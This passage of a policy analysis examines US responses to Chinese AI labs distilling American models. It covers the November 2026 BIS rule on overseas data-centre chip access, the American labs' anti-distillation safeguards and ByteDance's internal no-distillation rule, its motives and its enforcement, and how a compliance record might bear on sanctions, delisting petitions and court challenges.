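Trade diplomacy is the best-documented reason. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan in October 2025, Commerce paused export control actions affecting China and suspended the rule on listed companies' affiliates. According to Koren and Spicher, that rule would have added about 20,000 companies in China alone. One of Reuters' sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, had been trying to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* adds that the White House was especially cautious before Trump's three-day state visit to China. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool".

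The truce was still in force in late autumn. When BIS extended the suspension of its affiliates rule to January 10, 2027, China matched it by keeping its own export controls on 16 US entities suspended for two months from November 10, as Xinhua reported in *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The two suspensions expire at about the same time, so each government can respond quickly if the other drops its side of the deal.

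Beijing had also retaliated when the Pentagon listed Chinese companies. Two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list, China barred exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) to ten American companies. The ten included the defence manufacturer Oshkosh, the drone maker Red Cat and two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said this was a response to the Pentagon's move. The Pentagon's list mainly limits what the US military can buy. Blocking sanctions on a company the size of Alibaba would do far more damage, so the administration had good reason to expect a harsher response.

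Nearly 200 American startups had asked Washington not to cut off access to Chinese models, according to the July statement by China's Ministry of Commerce that CSET translated. The ministry had an interest in publicising the request, and nothing public shows that the request changed the administration's mind. It is also a stronger argument against blocking sanctions than against an Entity List designation, which would leave startups free to download Kimi K3. The startups had reason to worry even if they thought the distillation charges were weak, because the administration had earlier considered listing Chinese labs over the risks of open-source models themselves, according to Axios.

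The truce does not fully explain why no designation followed the July threats, because the administration took two other steps against Chinese access to chips in November, while the truce was in effect. Those steps, the listing of Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary and a broad new rule on overseas data centres, applied mainly to businesses in third countries. The administration may have found them easier to reconcile with the truce than naming DeepSeek or Moonshot. China's Commerce Ministry still threatened countermeasures on November 17 if the United States acted unilaterally on the data-centre controls, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

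### The November rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies have needed a licence to obtain advanced American AI chips for several years, but many could rent the same chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, restricts such rentals. The bureau said that Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

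The rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later starts providing that much computing power to such companies.

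Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so the threshold is equivalent to

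12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips

DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 chips of about the same speed in 2024, and leading developers now use far more. The limit therefore allows experiments and the training of small models, but is too low for training a new flagship. An operator cannot easily avoid it by splitting the work across sites, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one.

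BIS will review licence applications under the rule case by case, which is milder than the presumption of refusal that Megaspeed faces. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, an exception of obvious interest to ByteDance. Separately, the rule requires a licence for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless they are going to an American-owned company that meets certain reporting conditions.

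The market seems to have reacted before the deadline. By late November, data centre operators in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times.

BIS justified the rule by the danger that advanced models could support military and intelligence work. Its examples include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, disinformation and "algorithmic theft". Algorithmic theft might include distillation, but BIS does not have to find that a customer has stolen anything for the rule to apply. Whether it applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters, how much computing power it gets and what it uses that power for. A lab needs the same licence whether or not it distils models such as Claude.

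### Safeguards at the American labs

OpenAI and Anthropic also acted against distillation themselves. In February, Anthropic said it had built classifiers that look for distillation in its API traffic, including attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and tools that detect coordinated activity across many accounts. It said it had also tightened identity checks on the kinds of account that distillers had most often abused, and was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. OpenAI cut off accounts that tried to obtain its models' hidden reasoning traces.

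These defences can be effective without stopping every request, because each obstacle makes distillation more expensive. A lab that loses its accounts every few days has to keep buying new ones and may still miss some of the data it wanted. A lab that can obtain only final answers has to work out the intermediate reasoning itself or do without it.

The government's part in this is hard to assess, because the labs had begun blocking accounts well before Kratsios promised them help in April, and they had a commercial reason to continue without it.

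### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

On November 26, Reuters reported the clearest evidence so far that the safeguards were working. Two people familiar with the matter said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had hoped to finish training the model and release it by the end of the year, but the same person said the new data-centre rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

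One unnamed source is weak evidence for the cause of a delay, and a model of that size can run late for many reasons. But anyone close to Z.ai would have little reason to invent this explanation, because it implies that the company had been relying on American models, an accusation the Chinese government says is baseless. If the source is right, the delay is also evidence that distillation matters a good deal, since the lab's flagship would not have been held up by losing access to data it could easily do without.

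Z.ai still released a new model, GLM-5.4, on November 23, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, Z.ai's own engineering can make up for some of what it has lost.

Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta because the safeguards have made OpenAI's and Anthropic's harder to copy, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of the Reuters report. A person familiar with the company said the safeguards had slowed its work and that Google's and Meta's latest releases were attractive substitutes. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters. Anthropic had linked more than 23 million Claude exchanges to Moonshot in September, up from 3.4 million in its February account, so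 Moonshot had a lot of data to replace. The switch suggests that defences at two American developers will move much of the distillation elsewhere unless the other leading developers adopt similar ones.

The data-centre rule could hurt Moonshot more than Z.ai. Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Moonshot expects that losing all overseas access would lengthen the gap between its major releases from the usual six months or so to a year or more, delaying its next model, Kimi K4, to around the middle of 2027. It has stepped up its efforts to rent capacity in Europe, but that may not help much because the rule applies to data centres wherever they are. It also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

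These estimates for the rule are forecasts. When Reuters published them, the rule had been in force for only a week, existing services could continue into February, and BIS could still grant licences. But the sources said the safeguards had already had an effect.

Neither the safeguards nor the rule required the government to find that a particular company had distilled an American model. OpenAI and Anthropic close accounts on their own judgement, and BIS can refuse a data centre a licence without examining how the centre's customer trained its models. A Chinese lab that does not distil loses no training data because of the safeguards, but it faces the same licence requirement as Moonshot if it wants to train a flagship model on advanced American chips abroad.

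## ByteDance's rule, its enforcement and the dispute over its motive

ByteDance seems to have adopted its no-distillation rule in two stages. In 2023 it told its engineers to keep text generated by OpenAI's GPT models out of its training data. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, it explicitly extended the ban to rivals' open-weight models. Much of the argument about ByteDance's motive treats the two stages as a single decision, although their circumstances were quite different.

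### The August reports

Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu broke the story on August 5 in The Information's *ByteDance’s Founder Rules Out Distillation on AI Models*. According to Shopifreaks' summary, *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming rules out distillation on its AI models* (2026), Zhang had told an all-hands meeting of Seed that ByteDance would not use distillation to speed up its models, even if it fell behind Chinese rivals. He wanted ByteDance to "sacrifice some short-term gains for longer-term goals". Pekingnology notes that the report did not explain those goals.

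The next day two Chinese outlets published almost the same quotation, each citing its own source inside ByteDance. Reuters, citing The Paper, reported that Zhang had asked for "long-termism and delayed gratification" instead of using other people's output to climb the leaderboards. Luo gave nearly identical words in the Beijing News. Two people recalling a speech from two weeks earlier would probably not have matched so closely, so the outlets may have shared a source or a company briefing, and their stories only weakly confirm each other.

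The technology journalist Luo Yihang published a longer account in Guixinren the same day, citing anonymous people familiar with ByteDance's internal discussions. It confirmed the quotation in The Information and added a blunter one that Zhang had reportedly told Seed several times: "We can accept being temporarily behind, but do not distill."

Two executives have since defended the policy under their own names. Chief executive Liang Rubo told a company-wide meeting on August 6 that ByteDance would keep developing its language models itself and accept being behind for a while, according to Yicai's *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会* (2026). Zhu Wenjia's December speech was more public, because Seed published the text on its official account. Cailian Press' *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (2026) reprints it. Both executives gave reasons for the policy, but the details of its scope and enforcement come from unnamed sources.

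### What the rule covers

According to the Guixinren account that Pekingnology summarises, Seed's researchers may distil ByteDance's own models but not a competitor's, whether closed or open-weight. 罗 also reports a strict internal ban on distilling open-source models.

TechNode cautions that the original report described a statement at a Seed meeting, not a company-wide ban on every form of distillation. A rule for the Seed lab would not necessarily bind a product team elsewhere in ByteDance that trained a small model for its own app.

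The reports also differ in how strict they make the rule sound. In some, Zhang says Seed will not "rely on" distillation, which would allow a little of it, unlike the wording "do not distill." Zhu's speech is closer to the stricter wording. He said distillation was the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months, and that Seed had discussed it and decided against it.

None of this settles some cases that would be common in a large lab. A researcher might ask Claude to grade Seed's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic counted that as distillation when it accused DeepSeek, but a strict reading of "training on a rival's outputs" might cover only text that the student model learns to predict. A lab might also use a rival model to filter its training data, which would affect what the student learns even though the rival generated none of the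 text.

Zhang Chi, the former Seed researcher, said on the Into Asia podcast that ByteDance's international divisions can use Cursor, a programming tool that gives access to Claude. He expected future Chinese models to be built partly with such tools. Claude could then write some of the software that trains a Seed model. This would not be distillation in the usual sense, because the model would not train on Claude's text, but critics in Washington might give that distinction little weight.

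### The 2023 ban and The Verge's report

The Guixinren account traces the rule to April 2023. Some engineers had been using data from OpenAI's API in research on a smaller model. ByteDance introduced checks on API use, and the model team barred GPT-generated material from the training data. Later the company sampled its own models' outputs and measured how similar they were to GPT's.

The Verge had published a much less flattering account of the same year in December 2023. *ByteDance is secretly using OpenAI’s tech to build a competitor* (Heath, 2023) reported from internal documents that ByteDance had relied on OpenAI's API in nearly every phase of building its main language model, then code-named Project Seed, including training and evaluation, and that staff regularly reached the limit of their API allowance. Heath had also seen conversations on Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging platform,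 about how to "whitewash" the evidence through "data desensitization". ByteDance bought its access through Microsoft, which, like OpenAI, prohibited using GPT's outputs to build competing models.

According to the same documents, ByteDance had ordered the team a few months earlier to stop using GPT-generated text at any stage of development. The order came around the time Chinese regulators cleared Doubao for release. But Heath's sources said employees kept using the API in ways that broke the terms, such as to evaluate the model behind Doubao. One person with first-hand knowledge said of the company that "they really just don't want to get caught".

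OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account on the day the story appeared. Its spokesperson called ByteDance's use of the API "minimal" and said OpenAI would investigate further. That description partly supports ByteDance, but it may cover only the suspended account, and ByteDance also bought access through Microsoft.

ByteDance gave slightly different replies to different outlets. It told The Verge that it had used GPT-generated data for annotation early in Project Seed and had removed the data from its training set around the middle of 2023. It told AI Business (*TikTok Parent Allegedly Used OpenAI's API to Build Rival Models*) that a small group of engineers had used the API for a small experimental model, which never launched, and had stopped in April. Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* (2023) also reports safeguards from April. The dates are consistent if ByteDance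 banned new GPT data in April and took until the summer to remove the old data. The two accounts of what the data was used for are harder to reconcile, unless the experimental model was an early part of Project Seed.

All sides agree that ByteDance's engineers used GPT output in developing models, that the company ordered them to stop during 2023, and that some use for evaluation continued afterwards. They disagree about how much GPT data there was and whether it reached the main model. ByteDance said it had quickly corrected a small lapse, but Heath reported that the practice was widespread and that some employees tried to hide it.

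Guixinren's 2026 account is very close to ByteDance's version of events. The company's statement to AI Business already included the small model, the April order and the similarity tests meant to catch annotators who used GPT. Luo's sources may have remembered the same events, but they provide little independent support for ByteDance's version. The Verge's documents are evidence against part of it.

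*赌注十万亿* (高, 2026) quotes a third version from an unnamed executive at a large Chinese technology company. The executive said that ByteDance at first distilled like everyone else, and that Zhang later concluded a company of its size could not rely on other people's models. This is hearsay, but it fits both the leaked documents and the later ban.

A remark by Zhang Chi is more awkward for ByteDance, because he joined Seed long after the first ban. Comparing Chinese and American training data in April 2026, he said that "we sort of spent too much time on distillation" and guessed that "we" had the best distillation technique. He had just been talking about American companies in general, so "we" probably meant the Chinese industry. He may also have meant self-distillation. If he meant that Seed was distilling rivals' models, the rule was not working.

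### Three debates inside Seed

From 2025 onwards, Seed's researchers asked at least three times for an exception, according to Pekingnology's summary of the Guixinren account.

They first made the request after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Some of them thought ByteDance had comparable people and computing power but no model that reasoned as well. They proposed adding answers from leading closed American models to Seed's training data while keeping the lab's own pre-training, but management refused.

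The second debate began around the end of 2025, when American labs were installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips in large numbers. US export rules kept those chips from Chinese companies, and ByteDance had to use the much weaker H20. Supporters of distillation could now argue that it was efficient, because a lab with little computing power cannot try every approach and a stronger model's outputs would point it towards those that already worked. The idea gained support within the lab, but management again did not approve it.

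Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off the third and fiercest debate. With far less money and a smaller staff than ByteDance, Moonshot had produced a language model close to the best American ones. Researchers proposed using frontier models to generate reasoning traces, code and examples of tool use on a large scale. Others warned that this could break terms of service and provoke accusations. Zhang also rejected the compromise that emerged in response, which was for Seed to distil only open-weight models because it could run them on its own servers without opening any accounts.

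Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Gao places the Seed meeting about two weeks before the story in The Information, or around July 22. Kratsios accused Moonshot and Bessent threatened sanctions that same week.

### How ByteDance enforces the rule

Pekingnology reports that after the meeting, Seed adopted a more explicit policy barring the distillation of open-weight models, including K3, and began to trace suspected cases. According to Yicai, the tools detect unusual API activity and filter data from open-source models more strictly, to stop researchers from privately using other companies' models to produce training data.

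The two tools cover different routes to distillation. Software that monitors API traffic could flag a researcher who sends a rival's model thousands of similar mathematics problems overnight. It would not detect the same researcher running K3 on ByteDance's own machines, because no request leaves the company. To detect that, Seed has to inspect the training data or track which models run on its servers. A filter might look for answers in which a model gives another company's name, or for text that closely resembles a known model's output, but it could miss paraphrased answers.

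Contractors may work on their own computers, so ByteDance has to check what they hand in, as it did with the 2023 similarity tests. AI Business reports that ByteDance compared its labelled data with OpenAI's results. This is more direct than comparing finished models because it can identify the batch a particular annotator copied.

These measures would probably stop casual violations. They seem less likely to stop a team that managers had quietly allowed to distil rival models, because ByteDance runs the checks itself. The reports by Yicai, 罗 and Pekingnology mention no penalties, outside inspections or violations caught by the new tools.

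### TikTok or technology

People close to ByteDance told The Information that its history with the US government over TikTok was one reason for the decision. According to Shopifreaks, they expected training on American models' outputs to bring more scrutiny from Washington, and ByteDance still runs TikTok's commercial business worldwide. Luo's sources said TikTok's future had "almost zero" weight in the decision. On August 6, Liang also dismissed talk of external pressure as outside speculation, Yicai reports. He said ByteDance wanted its team to delay gratification and build the technical foundations for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

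Headlines exaggerated this disagreement. Shopifreaks presented what The Information called "one reason" for the policy as the purpose of the whole policy. Pekingnology's headline calls the ban "unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern", but the sources it summarises ruled out only TikTok as a motive. ByteDance could still have worried about losing access to American chips. According to the same account, Seed's researchers suggested the open-weight compromise partly to avoid accusations and geopolitical tension, so the American risk did come up in the July debate.

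Everyone who spoke also had reasons to favour one account of the motive. Two weeks after Bessent's threats, Liang could hardly have told his staff that ByteDance chose its research methods to please Washington, especially while Beijing was calling those threats "AI hegemonism". The employees who mentioned TikTok may have been guessing if Zhang did not explain what he meant by longer-term goals.

The usual argument against the TikTok explanation is about timing. The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* argues that a policy from 2023 cannot have been designed to avoid sanctions that nobody threatened until 2026. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) makes a similar point and credits it to Pekingnology. That holds for sanctions over distillation, but American pressure on TikTok is much older. TikTok's chief executive faced a hostile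 congressional hearing in March 2023, a month before ByteDance introduced its checks. In January 2025 the app briefly went offline in the United States on the weekend before DeepSeek released R1, so Seed held its first debate when provoking Washington would have been especially risky. The dates are consistent with the TikTok motive but don't prove it.

ByteDance probably adopted the 2023 ban to protect its access to GPT, in which case neither explanation is needed. It was paying for GPT to run products outside China and stood to lose access if OpenAI or Microsoft caught it training on the outputs. The ban covered only GPT text, which fits a company concerned mainly with its contract. That motive is also consistent with the remark by Heath's source about not getting caught. If ByteDance had believed that distillation ruins research, it would have had reason to ban other teacher models as well.

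By July 2026, American terms of use no longer explained the rule. They do not stop anyone from running a Chinese open-weight model, and the compromise would have removed most of the danger from fake accounts and evaded restrictions. Zhang refused it when Seed badly needed better results, which is the best evidence that he believes what he says about technology.

K3 makes this less clear-cut, because Washington could have accused a lab that distilled it of indirectly copying Claude. That risk would explain avoiding K3 and other models with a disputed origin, but not refusing to learn from an open-weight model that an American company had released for anyone to use. ByteDance may still have preferred a blanket ban because it is easier to enforce, since nobody has to research each model's history before using it.

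The most plausible reading is that ByteDance banned GPT data in 2023 mainly to comply with its contract, and that Zhang later refused to loosen the ban mainly because he thought distillation would weaken Seed. By then the American threats had made refusing more attractive, and they may have made his refusal easier to defend to frustrated researchers. Only the people in those meetings know how much the threats influenced the decision.

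### Zhu Wenjia's reasons

Zhu knows this history firsthand, since Heath identified him as the leader of Project Seed in 2023. He gave his speech at a ByteDance scholarship ceremony, to young researchers the company might want to hire, so he had good reason to make the policy sound principled. His two arguments are still specific enough to examine.

Zhu first argued that distillation will soon stop being useful. He expects models to do more of their reasoning in "latent space", as internal numbers that are never turned into words, so copiers will have less reasoning to collect and what they do collect will be stranger. Seed has some experience with this approach. Cailian Press reports that in the same speech Zhu described Ouro, a set of small models that pass information through the same layers several times before producing any output, and Recycler, a design that reuses a model's internal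 states to reduce the information lost when reasoning through words. According to 邓 and 张, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses an architecture similar to Ouro's.

The forecast is reasonable, and the American labs' safeguards are already consistent with it. But a model that reasons in numbers still has to write its final answer, and a student model can learn a good deal from finished code or a finished proof, so distillation would lose only some of its value. The forecast also cannot explain the original ban, because in April 2023 there were no reasoning models whose traces could be copied. Anyone who rejects the sanctions motive because of the timing therefore has to reject this one for 2023 as well.

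Zhu's second argument, which he considered more important, was that adding several trillion tokens of high-quality distilled data in post-training improves a model quickly but leaves the lab unable to tell how good its pre-training was.

Suppose Seed is choosing between two pre-training recipes. In this invented example, the model from recipe A scores 50 on a test after ordinary post-training, and the model from recipe B scores 56. With a large amount of data distilled from the same rival model, the scores rise to 74 and 75. If repeated runs of the same recipe vary by about 2 points, the team can tell that B is better from the first comparison but not from the second. It might then spend months training its next flagship model with the worse recipe.

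A careful lab could avoid most of this by testing each model before it adds the distilled data. Zhu said that Seed's pre-training loss had fallen quickly this year, so the lab already has a measure that post-training cannot affect. But a low loss does not guarantee a good finished model, and running a second, undistilled version of every experiment would take scarce computing power. Zhang Chi said on Into Asia that Seed's team leaders concentrated on the benchmarks they were responsible for and that a poor result could hurt a person's evaluation. Those incentives might well lead people to stop asking why a score had gone up.

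邓 and 张 also report a part of the argument that is harder to answer, which is that a lab that takes another model's answers does not learn to produce such data itself, because it cannot see how the other company produced them. Zhang Chi made a similar complaint in April, months before ByteDance had a policy to defend in public. He said Chinese companies used distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines, and that this was one reason they were falling further behind.

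This also explains why ByteDance allows self-distillation. When Seed trains a small model on the outputs of a large one it built, any improvement still comes from Seed's own work, and its engineers can find out how the large model learned what the small one learns from it.

Zhu's example of several trillion tokens is far larger than anything in the American accusations. Anthropic's charge against Alibaba involves 28.8 million exchanges, each of which would have to yield more than 100,000 tokens to total even 3 trillion. But a company as large as ByteDance could generate that many tokens with an open-weight model on its own servers, so the argument applies best to the compromise that Zhang rejected in July.

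ByteDance objects to using other companies' models as the source of synthetic text, not to synthetic text as such. Zhu cited industry estimates that the leading American labs pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic, and treated this as an advantage that Seed has to match. ByteDance's plans therefore contradict another reason some commentators have given for the rule. 高, for example, attributes it partly to "model collapse", the finding that models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text lose the rarer patterns they had learned.

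### What the refusal has cost

Seed's language models have fallen behind those of much smaller companies. 高 reports that in early August the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 Max second, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max fourth, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 Max seventh, DeepSeek's V4 Flash eighth and ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro 21st. The Next Web adds that ByteDance's coding model and its programming tool Trae had done worse than earlier models from Z.ai and Moonshot.

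Liang told staff in August that leading foreign models had pulled further ahead of ByteDance's language models in the first half of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *直面大语言模型被海外SOTA拉开差距* (2026). In December Zhu said ByteDance was fairly clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and warned that it could end up in a very weak position or suffer serious consequences if it never caught up.

It is unclear how much of ByteDance's lag is due to the rule. According to 高, ByteDance employees told reporters that people inside the company see the refusal to distil as one reason for it. American accusers have named all four Chinese developers in the top eight. This could be because distillation helps a great deal, or because Anthropic and the US government looked hardest at their strongest competitors. Rank is also a crude measure, because the gap in scores between second and 21st place may be large or small.

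The chip shortage is a poor explanation for Seed's position within China, since Moonshot and DeepSeek work under the same American export rules with less money. Seed's own organisation may be part of the problem. Zhang Chi said the lab needed half a year for a full round of training, compared with a rumoured three months at Google, and that its models did better on benchmarks than in real use. But Seed's video model, Seedance, is among the best in the world, although ByteDance trained it largely on H20 chips. The lab can evidently reach the frontier without the best hardware, at least in video, where it has an enormous supply of its own data.

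The rule also makes it harder to catch up. Zhu estimated that a lab might have to generate 1,000 trillion tokens to get 100 trillion good enough for pre-training. A stronger model would presumably produce a larger usable share, and if that share rose from one in ten to one in five, the lab would need to generate only half as much. Seed could have run K3 on its own servers for this, but the July policy forbids it, so Seed has to use its own weaker models or buy the data.

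ByteDance can withstand this better than most companies. According to The Next Web, Doubao had 345 million monthly users by March, more than Alibaba's Qwen (166 million) and DeepSeek (127 million) combined. Most of them probably chose Doubao for everyday questions, and few would notice a lower rank on a test of difficult reasoning. The lag is more damaging among programmers and business customers, who compare models closely and can switch within a day. Liang told staff in August that such customers had become more important to ByteDance because AI was improving productivity faster than the company had expected.

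## How a record of not distilling could protect ByteDance

No American law or regulation exempts a company from sanctions because it has a rule against distillation. Any protection the rule gives ByteDance is therefore indirect, and most of it depends on what the company could prove to officials, judges and business partners who have no particular reason to believe it.

### Nothing for an American lab to report

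OpenAI and Anthropic found the distillation campaigns they have made public by looking at traffic to their own models. If nobody at Seed extracts answers from Claude, Anthropic has no such traffic to trace to ByteDance, and the committee that runs the Entity List has no "specific and articulable facts" about distillation to act on. This protection comes from behaviour alone, so ByteDance would have it even without a written rule.

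Anthropic has so far not accused ByteDance of distillation, which is consistent with a record of not distilling, and the lack of an accusation becomes slightly stronger evidence as detection improves. According to Zhou, Anthropic added further safeguards in October, including one that restricts users from editing the earlier part of a conversation to draw out Claude's reasoning.

But a lab can send a great many prompts to a rival's model without distilling it. Suppose Seed wanted to compare its own models with Claude on 5,000 test questions, asked each question four times, and repeated the comparison for ten versions of Claude. That would take

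5,000 × 4 × 10 = 200,000 exchanges

which is more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Seed would also need disguised accounts to run the test at all, so Anthropic could easily take it for distillation. To get the full benefit of good behaviour, ByteDance would have to forbid disguised access to closed American models for any purpose, and the press accounts of its rule do not go that far.

Even if ByteDance does not distil rival models, Anthropic could still mistake another lab's traffic for ByteDance's, which is a real risk when resellers mix their customers' requests. The committee could also act on a risk of future conduct, or on grounds unrelated to distillation.

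### What the company knew

If an American lab found traffic from Seed, ByteDance could say that employees had broken its rule. That would be believable only if the rule was older than the violation and ByteDance had made some effort to enforce it.

The defence would help most under rules that require knowledge, such as the 2022 trade-secret Act and the cyber order's clause on receipt or use. If Treasury argued that ByteDance should have known, the company could reply that its checks were a reasonable attempt to find out. Under the Entity List or the cyber order's other clauses, officials could accept that an employee had acted alone and still designate ByteDance.

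American courts also tend to hold companies responsible for what their staff do at work. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld Hilton's antitrust conviction even though managers testified that they had twice told a purchasing agent to stay out of a boycott of suppliers. The company was liable despite those instructions because the agent had been doing his job. Although that was a criminal antitrust case, the same reasoning fits a Seed researcher who distils Claude to improve a Seed model.

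ByteDance's history weakens the defence further, because employees reportedly kept misusing GPT after the company's 2023 order. According to The Verge's report, as copied on TechYes (2023), Zhang closely monitored Project Seed, so an official might doubt that large-scale distillation could have happened without his knowledge. However, the story of a rule-breaking employee is more plausible because the same report describes a similar case at Google, where some employees tried to use ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and a researcher quit in protest.

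### Credit for a compliance programme

American agencies give companies credit for compliance programmes only when setting penalties for violations. Treasury calculates fines using the enforcement guidelines in an appendix to part 501 of its regulations. The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA for a prohibited payment of $1 million is $2 million, twice the payment. If Treasury considers the case egregious but the company reported it voluntarily, the starting figure is half the maximum, or $1 million. Treasury then adjusts that figure for other factors, including whether the company had a serious compliance programme at the time. Commerce has similar guidelines for breaches of export rules.

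The procedure for contesting a fine also starts from an alleged violation. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act, an older sanctions law, a company has 30 days after a penalty notice to request a hearing and set out any "claims for mitigation", according to the regulations on eCFR. A designation involves no such notice. Officials who designate a lab for copying Claude decide that it threatens American interests, and the penalty guidelines do not govern that decision. ByteDance could invoke the guidelines if it broke export rules, for instance by obtaining banned chips, but it would then need a compliance programme for buying chips.

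The guidelines still give some idea of what officials find persuasive. In its 2019 framework for compliance programmes, Treasury asks for management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. ByteDance has plenty of management commitment, and press accounts describe some controls and testing but mention no formal risk assessment, staff training or independent audit.

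### Petitions for removal

A record could also help ByteDance after a designation. A BIS (2008) rule gave companies on the Entity List an explicit right to ask for removal. BIS guidance requires the request to be in English and state its basis. Commerce estimates that a request takes about 15 hours to prepare (PolicyRisk, *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests*, 2026), though a company of ByteDance's size would surely spend far longer.

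Under the BIS regulation, a removal request goes to the committee that made the listing, where any one department can block it. The committee's decision is final, and BIS's published procedures rule out the ordinary administrative appeal. Under the same procedures, the committee must regularly review the list and check whether the reasons for each listing still apply. Some requests succeed, and in one rule BIS removed a single party because the committee had approved its request.

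Treasury has a separate process for removing companies from its sanctions list. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Procedures governing delisting from the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List*, a blocked company can request a meeting, which Treasury may decline, and Treasury must give a written decision after its review. Since June 2026, companies have been able to petition through an online portal, where they can also request a "courtesy document" explaining why they were listed, according to Global Sanctions' *US De-listing*. ByteDance would need that explanation to know which accounts, dates or models to address in its petition.

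Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) gives the usual grounds for removing sanctions as a positive change in behaviour, a basis that no longer exists, or mistaken identity. These grounds suit a company that has stopped distilling better than one that never distilled. A lab that had copied Claude could dismiss the managers responsible, delete the data and promise not to do it again. ByteDance would have to persuade Treasury that the sanctions were wrong from the start. The regulation allows that argument, but ByteDance would need detailed logs to make it.

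Chinese law could prevent ByteDance from showing its records to American investigators. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Beijing might approve a disclosure that cleared ByteDance, but it has called the American charges groundless and may not want a leading Chinese company to submit to an American inquiry into them.

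### How courts have weighed companies' evidence

The US government has not publicly designated any company for distillation, so no court has ruled on such a designation. The best guide to how a court might rule is a series of lawsuits over the Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies.

The phone maker Xiaomi won its case against the Pentagon, which had listed it as a Communist Chinese military company in January 2021. The Pentagon produced only a two-page document to defend the decision in court, according to Thompson Hine's *Company Designated as a Communist Chinese Military Company Obtains Court Injunction* (2021). The Cato Institute reports that the Pentagon relied on two facts, an award to Xiaomi's chief executive and the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. Judge Rudolph Contreras pointed out that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the maker of a well-known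 chilli sauce. He granted a preliminary injunction in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia), and in May 2021 the Pentagon agreed to an order ending the designation. Xiaomi won because the evidence against it was thin, and its internal policies had little to do with the outcome.

The drone maker DJI is a closer parallel because it pointed to its own policy, which prohibits the use of its drones in combat. It had also suspended sales to business partners in Russia and Ukraine. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia still upheld DJI's designation. He wrote that whether DJI's policies prohibit military use "is irrelevant", since soldiers had fitted its drones with explosives anyway. An appeals court later reversed that part of the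 ruling on other grounds and did not discuss the remark.

ByteDance's rule is more relevant to a distillation charge than DJI's policy was to the Pentagon's. ByteDance's rule covers its own researchers, whereas DJI was trying to control what other people did with drones it had already sold. A charge of distillation would be false if the researchers followed the rule. Otherwise ByteDance, much like DJI, would have a policy that had failed to prevent the conduct at issue.

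DJI twice wrote to the Pentagon that Chengtong, a Chinese state-owned investor, no longer held a stake in the company. The Pentagon preferred commercial database reports that still listed Chengtong, and Friedman held that it was entitled to do so because DJI's letters were unsworn. DJI later submitted a sworn declaration, but Friedman could not consider it because the Pentagon did not have it when making its decision.

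DJI still won that point because the Pentagon did not know how large the stake was and so could not show control. The Pentagon also linked DJI to a military-civil industrial zone in Xi'an, partly by citing a building that was actually in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 miles away. Friedman rejected that finding too, saying the Pentagon had to support its findings and DJI did not have to refute unsupported ones. He upheld the designation on other grounds. The law firm White & Case concluded that a challenge needs the right factual record and early preparation.

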